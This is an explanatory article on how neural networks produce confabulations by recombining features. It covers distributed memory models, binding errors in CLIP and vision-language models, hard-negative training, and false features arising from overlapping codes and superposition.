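# Confabulation from recombined features in neural networks, and how training suppresses it

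## Distributed representations and what counts as a confabulation

In research on artificial neural networks, a confabulation is a combination of features from several learned items that matches none of them, but that a network produces as if it were learned or true. For example, an image generator may draw a shirt with one sleeve, or a language model may write a biography in which every detail is plausible but the person never lived that life. The neutral term for such a combination is a blend, which becomes a confabulation when it takes the place of a memory or an answer. Hallucination is the broader term for any plausible but false or impossible output, whatever its cause.

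The word "confabulation" has had a technical use since at least 1986, when Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations*, traced such errors to the way networks store what they learn in connections that many items share.

### Units, weights and patterns

A neural network consists of simple processing units. Each unit has a level of activity, which is just a number, and sends signals to other units along connections. Every connection has a weight. Through a positive weight an active unit excites the next one, and through a negative weight it inhibits it. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, built a small memory of this kind, with activities between −1 and +1. Unit *i* receives from the other units the sum

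$$s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the activity of unit *j* and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from *j* to *i*. The unit adds any input from outside the network, and its activity rises or falls accordingly. They let each simulation run for 50 cycles, more than enough for the activities to stop changing. The set of activities at that point is the activity pattern. When the pattern fades, only the weights remain.

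A feature is a property that the network represents, such as being an ape or having spots. A local representation gives each item its own unit. Its best-known caricature is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that represents one's grandmother and nothing else. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit is part of many patterns. Similar items then have similar patterns. In an example from McClelland's *Memory as a Constructive Process*, the visual patterns for a cheetah and a leopard share far more units with each other than either shares with the pattern for a flamingo.

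Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Hinton and colleagues represent chimpanzees as a pattern over one group of units, reserved for whoever does the liking, and onions as a pattern over another group, reserved for what they like. Learning changes the weights on connections from the units active for chimpanzees, so that the chimpanzee pattern comes to evoke the onion pattern. Gorillas have a similar pattern over the first group, so many of the altered connections also start from units that are active for gorillas. The same weight changes therefore raise the network's estimate of how likely it is that gorillas like onions.

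If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the weights from the units that all apes share move back, and the link to onions remains mainly in the weights from units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes. The estimate for gorillas falls but may stay above its starting value. This does not happen automatically in a network with one unit per animal, because changing the chimpanzee unit's connections does not affect the gorilla unit. The designer has to add another process, such as letting activity spread from each unit to the units for similar animals. Hinton and colleagues concede that this addition makes the two kinds of code hard to tell apart, since in both a single concept activates many units.

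Local codes also make it hard to add a new item, because the network needs a spare unit that already has suitable connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that even one unit connects to six particular others is one in a million. A distributed code instead adds the item through small changes to many weights.

### Memory as inference

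A conventional computer stores each item at an address and uses that address to retrieve a copy. People often recall an item from a description of it instead. Hinton and colleagues give the example "actor, intelligent, politician", which many people can complete quickly, and point out that retrieval can succeed even when part of the description is wrong. In a distributed network, the description activates part of a pattern and the connections fill in the rest.

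They explain this by treating memory as a kind of inference. Each active unit stands for a small property of the item, called a microfeature. Each weight acts as a rule of thumb, which they call a microinference: if one microfeature is present, another probably is too (or probably is not, if the weight is negative). Any pattern satisfies some of these rules and violates others. Activity changes until the network settles into a pattern that violates the rules less than any neighbouring pattern does. Some models of associative memory express the total violation as a single number, the energy of the state.

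Storing an item therefore means changing the rules until its pattern is stable in this sense. But changes made for several items can also stabilise patterns the network was never given. Hinton and colleagues call a stable pattern a genuine memory if its stability comes from weight changes made when that same pattern occurred before, and a confabulation if it comes from changes that stored several different earlier patterns. They write that, as far as the subject is concerned, a confabulation "may be indistinguishable from the real thing".

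The reason a network can't distinguish a confabulation from a memory is easiest to see in a single weight. Suppose that, for each stored pattern, the network adds 1 to the weight between two units if their activities agree and subtracts 1 if they disagree. After three patterns, a weight of +1 means that the units agreed in two patterns and disagreed in the third, but the weight does not record which two. A stable state can therefore draw on an agreement from patterns A and B at one connection and from B and C at the next, and the sums don't distinguish this from a state supported by the same pattern at every connection. During recall, the network has only its current activity and these sums, so telling a memory from a confabulation requires something more, such as a list of the training items or a second system with its own record.

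A strong response is no guarantee either. McClelland and Rumelhart simulated a boy who meets fifty dogs, each with a different name. Sixteen units represented the dog's appearance and eight represented its name. Each dog was a distortion of one prototype, with each visual value flipped with probability 0.2. After training, the network responded more strongly to the prototype than to any distortion of it. The prototype may not have been new, since one or two of the fifty dogs would be expected to match it exactly by chance (0.8 to the power 16, times 50, is about 1.4). But one or two exposures among fifty cannot explain the stronger response, which depended on how well the pattern agreed with the whole collection.

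In a second simulation, McClelland and Rumelhart trained a network on distorted patterns for dogs, cats and bagels, with the dog and cat prototypes moderately similar (a correlation of 0.5). Given a full visual pattern or a name, the network completed it correctly, with no apparent mixing of dog and cat. Given only a part of the picture that dogs and cats have in common, it produced what they call "a blended response". So a network can store two similar items in the same weights and recall each correctly, but blend them when a cue fits both.

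Hinton and colleagues thought this blurring of recall and plausible reconstruction was characteristic of human memory as well. McClelland compares remembering to an archaeologist assembling a dinosaur from bones that may belong to more than one animal. He also cites evidence that people who have heard "dog" in one sentence and "bone" in another sometimes recall the two together, along with other words from both sentences. *GENESIS* (2025) describes a computational model of human memory that generates new items by recombining stored episodes, and speculates that false memories might form when these items are themselves stored as episodes. If that happens, the definition of confabulation by origin becomes less clear, because the second time an invented pattern is produced, it really has occurred before.

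### The same overlap generalises

This kind of interference can be prevented altogether by making the patterns for different items orthogonal, so that multiplying any two unit by unit gives products that sum to zero. What the network learns about one item then leaves the others untouched, but it also learns nothing about gorillas from chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues treat generalisation and interference as the same effect. Transfer between items is harmful when the task is to remember unrelated items exactly, but it is most of what makes the network useful when similar things behave alike. Whether gorillas resemble chimpanzees in their response to onions is a fact about gorillas, which no arrangement of the weights can determine in advance.

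The way examples are presented to the network matters, though. McClelland describes what happens when a network that already has knowledge of birds must quickly learn about penguins, which swim and cannot fly. The new weights damage what it had learned about other birds. If training mixes penguins with continued examples of other birds, the network gradually learns the exception and keeps its earlier knowledge.

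### What training changes

Training changes the weights to lower a number called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent computes, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

The rule in McClelland and Rumelhart's model, the delta rule, is a simple case. Let $e_i$ be the input that unit *i* receives from outside, and take as the loss half the squared gap between $e_i$ and $s_i$, summed over the units. With the activities held fixed, a step downhill is

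$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(e_i - s_i)\,a_j$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant. If the other units supply too little input to unit *i*, the weights from units with positive activity go up; if they supply too much, those weights go down. Learning stops when the two match. Repeated exposure will find weights that reproduce every training pattern if such weights exist, which they do only when a weighted sum of the other units' activities can predict the outside input to each unit.

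The loss includes the gap only for patterns that appear in training. Gradient descent therefore affects a blend that never appears in training only through the weights that the blend shares with training items.

Regularisation is any constraint added to training that favours simpler solutions. One common form adds a penalty $\lambda \sum w^2$ to the loss, so that a large weight persists only where it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Another stops training early. Both favour weights that fit many examples over weights that fit one odd example. This can remove a blend that depended on chance details of a few examples, but it can also produce a blend by removing a distinction that matters.

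The support of a distribution is the set of outputs that have non-negligible probability under it. For photographs of ordinary shirts, the support includes countless images of two-sleeved shirts that appear in no training set, but effectively excludes shirts with one sleeve. An output can therefore be new and still lie well within the support, and a good image generator should produce many such outputs. Testing whether an output lies within the support is less useful for factual text, because a sentence that gives the wrong birthplace looks just like thousands of true sentences. The error can be found only by checking the sentence against the facts.

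### Other senses of the word

Clinicians first used the term "confabulation" for a false memory that a patient produces without intending to deceive. The patient usually has what *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes as a great feeling of rightness about the memory. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who has frontal brain damage. He correctly reports that he is married with four children, but says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. Asked how he can have four children after four months, he says, falsely, that they are adopted.

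According to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Korsakoff first described confabulation in amnesic patients, and Bonhoeffer in 1901 distinguished dream-like, spontaneous confabulations from those that cover a gap in memory. The gap-filling kind draws on real memories that the patient has displaced in time, which is fairly close to recombination. The resemblance is limited, though, because the 1986 definition requires neither damage nor a feeling of rightness, and an intact network confabulates because of how it stores information.

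Several older clinical definitions also require a confabulation to be false. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* objects that the same confabulatory process can happen to produce a true representation. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) instead defines confabulation as a case in which what a person seems to remember does not depend, in the right way, on an earlier representation of it. His subject is human memory, but his criterion, like the one Hinton and colleagues used, concerns how the content was produced, so a confabulation can be true by luck.

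Hinton later applied the word "confabulation" to language models, arguing that they store weights rather than text. *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* quotes him and rejects the conclusions it finds in his remarks, including that such errors are no problem because people make them too. The 1986 account does not depend on that conclusion, since it explains how a false pattern can become stable, not whether the resulting errors are acceptable.

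Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the term in a different, narrower sense in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They call a language model's wrong answer a confabulation if the model neither answers correctly nor expresses uncertainty under any tested rewording, change of instruction or change in how it selects its words. If some variant produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. Testing more variants can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured rate of confabulation is an upper limit on the knowledge that the model cannot reach.

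This definition classifies errors differently from the 1986 sense. A model that repeats a popular falsehood from its training text under every phrasing confabulates by the test of Kim and colleagues, although it has combined nothing. A biography that blends two people's lives would count as a semantic illusion if one rewording corrected it, even though it would still be a blend. Two other papers use the word more broadly. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) applies it to what people without expertise invent when answering questions from memory, and uses these inventions as test material. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) applies the word to unsupported claims in generated explanations of a model's internal activity. In that paper, an index of confabulation rose as training made the explanations better at reconstructing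 the activity, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96 in three models, but whether the two must rise together remains open.

Any proposed mechanism for confabulation, in the sense of recombined features, should explain what produces the blend, what training does to it, and where the correction fails. In the small example of the apes, the units that all apes share produce the network's estimate about gorillas. Training on facts about gibbons and orangutans lowers that estimate, but some of it may remain because the network has never received a fact about gorillas.

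## Features joined in the wrong combination

A network can represent every feature of its input correctly and still report something that is not there, because it combines the features wrongly. For example, it may report a blue square when given a picture of a red square and a blue circle, which is called a binding error. Like the blends described so far, a binding error recombines features that really occurred. But those features can come from two objects in the same picture or two words in the same sentence, so the network does not have to confuse one memory with another.

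### Why letter scores cannot separate "wig" from "weg"

The simplest case is a miniature language from the 1986 chapter by Hinton and colleagues. Each string starts with *w* or *l*, followed by *i* or *e*. Of the four strings that end in *g*, "wig" and "leg" are words, but "weg" and "lig" are not. The only other possible last letter never makes a word. Each letter in each position has its own unit, and a single decision unit should become active only for words.

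The decision unit adds up the weights from the active letter units and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Each weight is in effect a score for one letter. Whatever the scores are,

$$(s_w+s_i+s_g)+(s_l+s_e+s_g)=(s_w+s_e+s_g)+(s_l+s_i+s_g)$$

The left side is the total for the two words, and the right side is the total for the two nonwords. The two sides are equal because they contain the same letters. If both words exceed the threshold, both sides are greater than $2\theta$, so at least one nonword must also exceed the threshold. This is true for any weights, so no method of learning them can prevent it.

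The accepted nonword also gets a higher score than either real word. Suppose the readout accepts "wig" and "leg" and rejects "lig". By the equation, the score of "weg" is the score of "wig" plus the score of "leg" minus the score of "lig". Since "lig" scores less than either word, "weg" scores more than either. For example, if *w* and *e* each score 1, the other letters score 0 and the threshold is 0.5, then "wig" and "leg" each score 1, "lig" scores 0 and "weg" scores 2.

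Training the additive readout does not help. Suppose the target is 1 for words and 0 for nonwords, and the four strings occur equally often. Each of the letters *w*, *l*, *i* and *e* then occurs in one word and one nonword, so no letter alone indicates whether a string is a word. The additive readout with the smallest squared error gives all four strings a score of 0.5, and gradient descent converges to this solution.

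### Two dots, four active units

In the miniature language, each string still produces its own pattern of active units, so the code contains the information, but the readout is too simple to use it. A code can also lose the information altogether. Hinton and colleagues describe a network with one group of units for horizontal position and another for vertical position. A dot at $(x_1, y_1)$ activates one unit in each group. Two dots, at $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, activate four units, and two dots at $(x_1, y_2)$ and $(x_2, y_1)$ activate the same four. No later stage can then recover which *x* goes with which *y*. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem.

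A conventional computer avoids joining features in the wrong combination by storing each dot's two coordinates together in one record. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* gives the example of a yellow triangle next to a blue circle and suggests that vision can use space in a similar way. Most surfaces are opaque, so an observer sees only one thing at each location. A network with separate maps of colour and shape can therefore treat properties at the same place as belonging to the same object.

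### Units for combinations

Another solution is the conjunctive unit, which responds to a combination of features but not to any one of them alone. For the miniature language, Hinton and colleagues add a unit for *w* followed by *i* and another for *l* followed by *e*. The first could have a weight of 1 from each of its letters and a threshold of 1.5, so that one letter alone can't activate it. The decision unit then needs input only from these two units and the unit for *g*.

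A network can learn such units if it has a hidden layer (units between the input and the output) with a nonlinear response. With random starting weights, some hidden unit will respond slightly more to *w* and *i* together than its responses to the separate letters would predict. The additive part of the network can't reduce the remaining error, so gradient descent reduces it by enlarging that small excess. This works only if the training examples include nonwords, because a network trained only on "wig" and "leg", both labelled as words, can reach zero error by accepting every string.

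The drawback of using one unit per combination is the number of units it takes. With 100 positions on each of two axes, it takes 10,000 units, while a separate group for each axis takes 200 in total. A third property with 100 values raises those totals to a million and 300.

Hinton and colleagues propose coarse coding as an alternative that needs fewer units. Each unit responds to a wide zone that overlaps with others, and the set of active units identifies the exact point. With *n* units whose zones have radius *r* in a *k*-dimensional space, the number of positions the code can distinguish along a line is proportional to $n r^{k-1}$. In six dimensions, doubling the radius therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate. But if several points fall within one zone, different arrangements can activate the same units. As a rule of thumb, the zones should be about as wide as the distance between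 points, so the binding problem returns when a scene is crowded.

O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, apply the same idea to combinations of features. Their example has three colours and three shapes, and each scene contains two objects that differ in both. The 18 possible scenes form nine pairs with identical features, such as a red square with a green circle and a red circle with a green square. Six feature units cannot separate the two scenes in a pair. They add one unit that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. Exactly one scene in each pair contains any of these objects, so all 18 scenes produce different patterns. A separate unit for every combination would have required nine additional units.

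That single unit does not make every combination easy to detect, though. An additive readout for green circles would need a positive weight from the unit to tell a green circle with a blue triangle from a green triangle with a blue circle, but a negative weight to tell a green circle with a red square from a green square with a red circle. O'Reilly and Busby expect a realistic network to have many such units, partly redundant with one another.

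O'Reilly and Busby also trained a network to answer questions about what two objects on a four-by-four grid were, where they were, and how one lay relative to the other. The network had 200 hidden units for 62,400 possible inputs. On familiar objects in new places, it was roughly 95% correct after training on about a quarter of the inputs and roughly 80% correct after training on about a tenth. On objects it had never seen, the error levelled off at about 15%. Their learning method combined error correction with competition between units and a rule that strengthens connections between units active together. It generalised about twice as well as a method that only corrected errors, so the constraints on learning mattered as well as the hidden layer. They thought the brain also needs to attend to one object at a time, in addition to using such codes.

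### What contrastive training leaves out

Large vision-language models, which process images and text together, do have hidden layers and could learn conjunctive units. Whether they learn them depends on what the training loss penalises. The model CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training presents *N* images with their *N* captions and computes the similarity $S_{jk}$ between every image *j* and every caption *k*. The loss for image *j* is

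$$\ell_j=-\log\frac{e^{S_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant, and a matching term covers each caption. This is a contrastive loss: it falls when the right caption is more similar to the image than the other captions are.

The other captions usually describe very different pictures. To match a picture of a horse eating grass to its caption, the model only has to rule out captions about things like kitchens and tennis players, and the words "horse" and "grass" are enough for that. It rarely has to rule out "the grass is eating the horse", so training does little to teach it which noun does the eating. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) supported this explanation in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* by shuffling the words of captions in two standard retrieval tests. Most models matched the shuffled captions to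 their images almost as well as the originals. This shows that a model can do well at the task without using word order, but not that this is why trained models neglect it.

A test called ARO uses more than 50,000 cases to measure whether models neglect how the words in a caption are combined. In one part, the model is given an image and chooses between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door", so guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP chose correctly in 62% of cases, X-VLM in 87%, and BLIP in 88%. Relations were harder, and BLIP was right only 66% of the time on spatial relations and 56% on verbs. In one case, it assigned a probability of 81% to a caption that had the grass eating the horse.

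### Training on the wrong combinations

One remedy is to include wrong combinations in the loss. Yuksekgonul and colleagues generated a false caption for each true one by swapping two nouns, adjectives or verb phrases, and added the false captions to the training batch. The sum in the loss then runs over 2*N* captions, and the loss directly penalizes the model if the swapped caption is as similar to the image as the true one. Wrong examples that differ only slightly from the right answer are called hard negatives. They also added similar images to each batch, and named the resulting model NegCLIP.

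NegCLIP raised the score on relations from 63% to 81% and on attributes from 62% to 71%, with little loss on ordinary tasks. The gains were larger on two tests of word order, from 46% to 86% and from 59% to 91%. But the false captions in those tests were shuffled sentences, which a reader can often reject without looking at the image.

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, checked whether existing tests could be solved without the image. They gave only the captions to two models, one that rates the plausibility of a statement and one that checks grammar. These models did better than the best CLIP models on 9 of 10 existing test tasks. Hsieh and colleagues then built a new test of 7,512 cases. They asked ChatGPT for fluent, sensible false captions, removed by hand any that happened to be true of the image, and selected cases so that neither plausibility nor grammar favoured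 the true caption. The text-only models' accuracy fell to about 50%.

They also retrained CLIP on captioned photographs with different kinds of hard negatives and compared the results on swapped captions from an older-style test and from the new one:

| Model | Older-style test | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before retraining | 71.6% | 63.3% |
| Retrained without hard negatives | 68.8% | 70.8% |
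| Retrained with one word replaced | 90.0% | 74.9% |
| Retrained with two words swapped | 94.5% | 76.2% |
| Humans | 100% | 99.5% |

Adding swapped captions to training raised scores by 26 points on the older-style test but only 5 on SugarCrepe. Training on replaced words, with no swaps, produced most of the older-style gain, as one would expect if the model had learned to recognise odd sentences. On SugarCrepe, continuing to train on the photographs helped more (7.5 points) than adding the swaps did. So penalising wrong combinations reduces binding errors, but much less than the early scores suggested. The penalty applies to whatever distinguishes the false examples from the true ones, and in rule-generated captions that was often the language alone.

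Larger models and training sets did not solve the problem in the 17 CLIP models that Hsieh and colleagues tested. The best score was 97% when the false caption named an object that was not in the picture, but 75% when it swapped the attributes of two objects and 67% when it swapped the objects themselves.

### Where the pairing survives

These scores could mean that CLIP's code has lost the pairing, as with the two dots, or that the readout can't use it, as with "wig" and "leg". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested the two encoders separately. They froze the model and trained a linear probe, a simple additive classifier, to read the colour of a named object from the embedding of a two-object scene. On a set of simple coloured shapes, in combinations it had not seen in training, the probe was correct 96% of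 the time from the image and 100% from the caption. Yet CLIP itself chose the right caption over the swapped one only 56% of the time.

Chance accuracy for the probe was 12%, but 50% is a fairer baseline, because a probe that knew the two colours and guessed which belonged to the cube would be right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders whose only task was to list the attributes present. Probes on these still reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so the advantage of CLIP's text encoder is smaller than it appears. Training a single linear transformation of the text embeddings, with swapped captions as hard negatives, improved CLIP's matching on several tests without changing the encoders. So at least for two objects, much of the error arises when CLIP compares the text with the image.

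In crowded scenes the code itself loses information. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, used pictures with 18 objects drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape. Let *O* list which combinations are present, *F* list which colours and shapes are present, and *Z* be the network's representation. They define the binding information beyond the features as

$$I(O;Z\mid F)=I(O;Z)-I(F;Z)$$

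where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. They estimated it by training probes on DINOv2-Large, a model that divides an image into patches and computes one vector for each patch and one summary vector for the whole image.

A linear probe recovered 0.8% of this information from the summary vector. A quadratic probe, which can multiply one part of the vector by another, recovered 37.9%, and a deep network recovered 42.4%. When Huang and colleagues restricted the quadratic probe to products of a colour signal and a shape signal, it still recovered most of what it had before, so the summary vector contains a partial conjunctive code. A probe that could select among all the patches recovered 94.1%, and it nearly always selected the patch with the object in question. The model keeps the pairing of colour and shape by location, as in Hinton's suggestion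 about maps, and loses more than half of it when it compresses the image into one vector.

Koishigarina and colleagues used a different model and only two objects per scene, which may explain why their 96% differs so much from the linear result. Huang and colleagues also tested a CLIP model with between one and seven colours and shapes, and found that the recovered share fell as the number of possible combinations rose. Their probes measure what a decoder can extract, but the model may not use all of it.

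### Crowded scenes and missing corners

Models that answer questions about images usually receive the image patches rather than a single summary, so they could in principle do better than CLIP. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested four of that year's leading models (Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini Ultra 1.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4v) on a task from human psychology. When the target was the only green object among red circles, all four found it every time, even with 50 distractors. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. People show a similar pattern when they don't have time to inspect objects one by one.

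Campbell and colleagues then asked the models to list every object in a scene, and counted the feature triplets in each scene. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape. They fill three corners of the same two-by-two table as in the miniature language, and the typical error is to report the missing fourth, a yellow X. The models made the most errors on the scenes with the most triplets. The number of objects had a separate effect, with more objects leading to more errors.

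Text-to-image models had the same difficulty. Campbell and colleagues generated scenes of real-world objects with Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3, Parti and Muse, and human raters compared the pictures with the descriptions. Errors were again most frequent when the description contained many triplets. Extra fingers are a different fault, in which the generator repeats a part rather than attaching it to the wrong object.

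When an image generator doesn't preserve which attribute belongs to which person or object, it may combine them according to common associations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe how an earlier DALL-E, asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, made a member of the audience disabled and the leader able-bodied. It correctly drew a blonde woman leading a meeting. They suspected that using CLIP's text encoder partly caused such errors in image generators. But Koishigarina and colleagues later found that the encoder preserves the pairing in simple captions, so the loss may come from how a generator uses the embedding.

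Counting errors are weaker evidence for a binding problem. Both kinds of model were accurate up to about five objects and much worse from six, and the question-answering models did worst when all the objects looked alike. Swapping colours or shapes between identical objects changes nothing, so this error must involve a failure to keep the objects apart, and many other weaknesses could also produce it. When Campbell and colleagues split a picture of three object pairs into three separate images, GPT-4v's accuracy at listing all the features rose from 85% to 100%. Splitting prevents features from crossing between pairs, but it also makes each picture simpler.

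### One object at a time

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that vision-language models bind features through spatial indices, which mark an object's location independently of its appearance. The paper traced binding errors to failures of these indices. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examined how one model, Qwen2.5-VL, represents single coloured shapes. Shapes that shared one feature had partly similar representations. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from a code built from separate colours and shapes, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from a purely conjunctive code, which represents each combination as a unit. When the model searched for a target, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

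This overlap also lets a model generalise, as in the example of the apes and onions. Campbell and colleagues therefore warned that further training on crowded scenes might fix the errors only by replacing the shared code with a separate code for each combination, which would make the model worse at handling new combinations. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied a remedy that keeps the shared code, in which the model writes down each object's coordinates in turn before it answers. In Molmo-7B, which is trained to do this, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote their coordinates. Replacing one object's attention pattern with another's tended to change the coordinates to match, so attention was helping to produce them.

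They then trained three other models, including Qwen2.5-VL, to point. They report that this eliminated binding errors in counting and visual search, and that the models improved on scenes unlike those in training. Pointing takes more steps as the number of objects grows, and these tasks are much simpler than describing a busy street.

Across these studies, models are least reliable at combining features when two objects could swap a property and the scene would still be plausible, as with a girl in white facing a man in black or a green X beside a yellow triangle. Reliability falls further when several objects share features or hide one another. In Huang and colleagues' tests on rendered scenes, DINOv2-Large kept 59% of the binding information with the camera high above the objects and 45% with the camera low, where more of them overlapped. It is unclear whether these findings hold for the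 largest commercial systems of late 2026, because Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024 and the newer studies examined smaller open models. Even the 2024 results varied considerably, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 listing the features of six objects without an error in the same picture task on which GPT-4v reached 85%.

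## False features when codes overlap

In a binding error, every feature in the output is in the input, but the features are paired incorrectly. A network can also output a feature that nothing in the input has, because the units active for one item also support features of other items. How often this happens depends mainly on how many items share each unit and how common the feature is.

### The chance of a false feature

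Hinton and colleagues calculated this chance for a network that turns written words into meanings. Its input units stand for letters in particular positions, its output units stand for features of meaning, and a layer of intermediate units connects the two. Each intermediate unit responds to a set of words, such as all words that begin with the same two letters, and sends input to the output unit for every feature that any word in its set has. An output unit switches on only if every active intermediate unit sends it input.

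Under this rule, the network never misses a feature of the word it is reading, because every unit the word activates has that word in its set. But it can add features the word doesn't have. Suppose "cat" activates only two intermediate units, one for words that begin with *ca* and one for words that end in *t*. The first sends input to the feature "vehicle" because of "car", and the second because of "boat". Both active units support the feature, so the network wrongly includes "vehicle" in the meaning of "cat".

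Let *p* be the share of words that have a given feature, *w* the number of words in each set, and *u* the number of intermediate units that each word activates. Take a feature that the current word lacks. An active unit has $w-1$ other words in its set, and the chance that none of them has the feature is $(1-p)^{w-1}$. The chance that this unit wrongly supports the feature is therefore $1-(1-p)^{w-1}$. The output unit needs support from all *u* units, so it switches on falsely with probability

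$$f=\left(1-(1-p)^{w-1}\right)^u$$

If each intermediate unit serves a single word, *w* is 1 and *f* is zero. With *u* = 20 and *w* = 40, a feature shared by 10% of words has a probability of about 0.72 of switching on falsely. If there were 1,000 such features, a typical word would have 100 of them, and about 650 of the other 900 would switch on falsely. For a feature shared by only 1% of words, the probability is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ with the same *u* and *w*.

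The table applies the formula to sets of different sizes, with 20 active units per word. The second column, $w/u$, is the number of words the network can store per intermediate unit.

| Words in each set | Words stored per unit | *f* if 10% of words have the feature | *f* if 1% of words have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.055 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 40 | 2 | 0.72 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 80 | 4 | 0.995 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
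| 160 | 8 | nearly 1 | 0.011 |

The network can store several words per unit almost without error if each feature is rare. Rarity helps less once the sets are so large that most contain a word with the feature. For example, a set of 160 words contains, on average, 1.6 words with a feature that 1% of words have.

The formula treats the sets as independent, so it underestimates the chance of false features for words with similar spellings. If "cot" were in all 20 of the sets that "cat" activates, every feature of a cot, however rare, would switch on for "cat". Hinton and colleagues also assume that no connections are missing. If some were, the output units would need a lower threshold to avoid losing true features, and that would let more false ones through. Adding intermediate units can compensate. But the calculation also leaves out connections between the output units and any training that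 adjusts individual weights to correct errors, both of which would make errors less likely.

### Clean-up and its errors

Hinton and colleagues included both in a simulation with 30 letter units, 20 intermediate units and 30 meaning units. The network learned 20 three-letter strings, each with a random meaning in which any given feature had a 0.2 probability of being present. If a designer had wired such a network by the fixed rule, with every intermediate unit serving ten words and every word using ten units, the formula would give a false-feature probability of *f* ≈ 0.24, or five or six false features per word. After long training, the trained network produced exactly the right pattern 99.9% of the time.

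Connections among the meaning units produced part of this accuracy. When the activity is close to a familiar meaning, these connections suppress features that do not belong to it and restore ones that do. Hinton and colleagues call this a clean-up effect.

They then removed one intermediate unit at a time and tested the network 10,000 times. It made 140 errors, typically spread over several words. Some errors had one or two features too many or too few, but 83 were exactly the meaning of another word. Two random meanings in this network differ in nearly ten of the 30 features on average, so a few stray mistakes would rarely produce an exact match. The damage had weakened the input, and clean-up had moved the activity to the familiar pattern of the wrong word.

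Clean-up had therefore turned a faulty combination into a real but wrong item. This item is no longer a blend by the definition used so far, but it is harder to detect because it would pass a check for impossible combinations. Hinton and colleagues compare the error to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, in which a person shown the word "peach" may say "apricot".

When Hinton and colleagues added noise to every connection of the intermediate units, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%. They then retrained the network without a few of the words, and it got much better at those words too, even though the pairings of strings and meanings were random. All the weights help to store every word, so removing noise from them for some words removes it for the rest. Retraining therefore corrected false outputs that it never penalised, but it worked because the weights had been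 almost right before the damage.

### Five features in a plane

Features in a modern network usually have no unit of their own, and researchers describe them as directions in the space of the network's activity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a network has more features to represent than it has dimensions. Such a network can give the features directions that are not quite at right angles, which is called superposition.

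Their model takes a list of *n* feature strengths, each between 0 and 1, compresses it into *m* numbers, and tries to recover the original list:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot h+b_i)$$

Here $W_i$ is the direction for feature *i*, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. A negative bias $b_i$ acts as a threshold. Before the bias, the reading for feature *i* is

$$W_i\cdot h=\lVert W_i\rVert^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j$$

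The first term is the true signal. The sum is interference, which is activity that other features cause in this feature's readout because their directions overlap.

With five features in two dimensions, the feature directions can form a regular pentagon. If each direction has length 1, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Directions that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart and overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The table gives the readings when one feature is fully active and when two non-neighbouring features are fully active.

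| Direction of the feature | Reading with only 0° active | After a threshold of 0.31 | Reading with 0° and 144° active | After a threshold of 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

The threshold removes all the interference when one feature is active, but when two are active, the network outputs only the absent feature that lies between them. Each active feature lowers the other's reading by 0.81, while the absent feature gains 0.31 from each.

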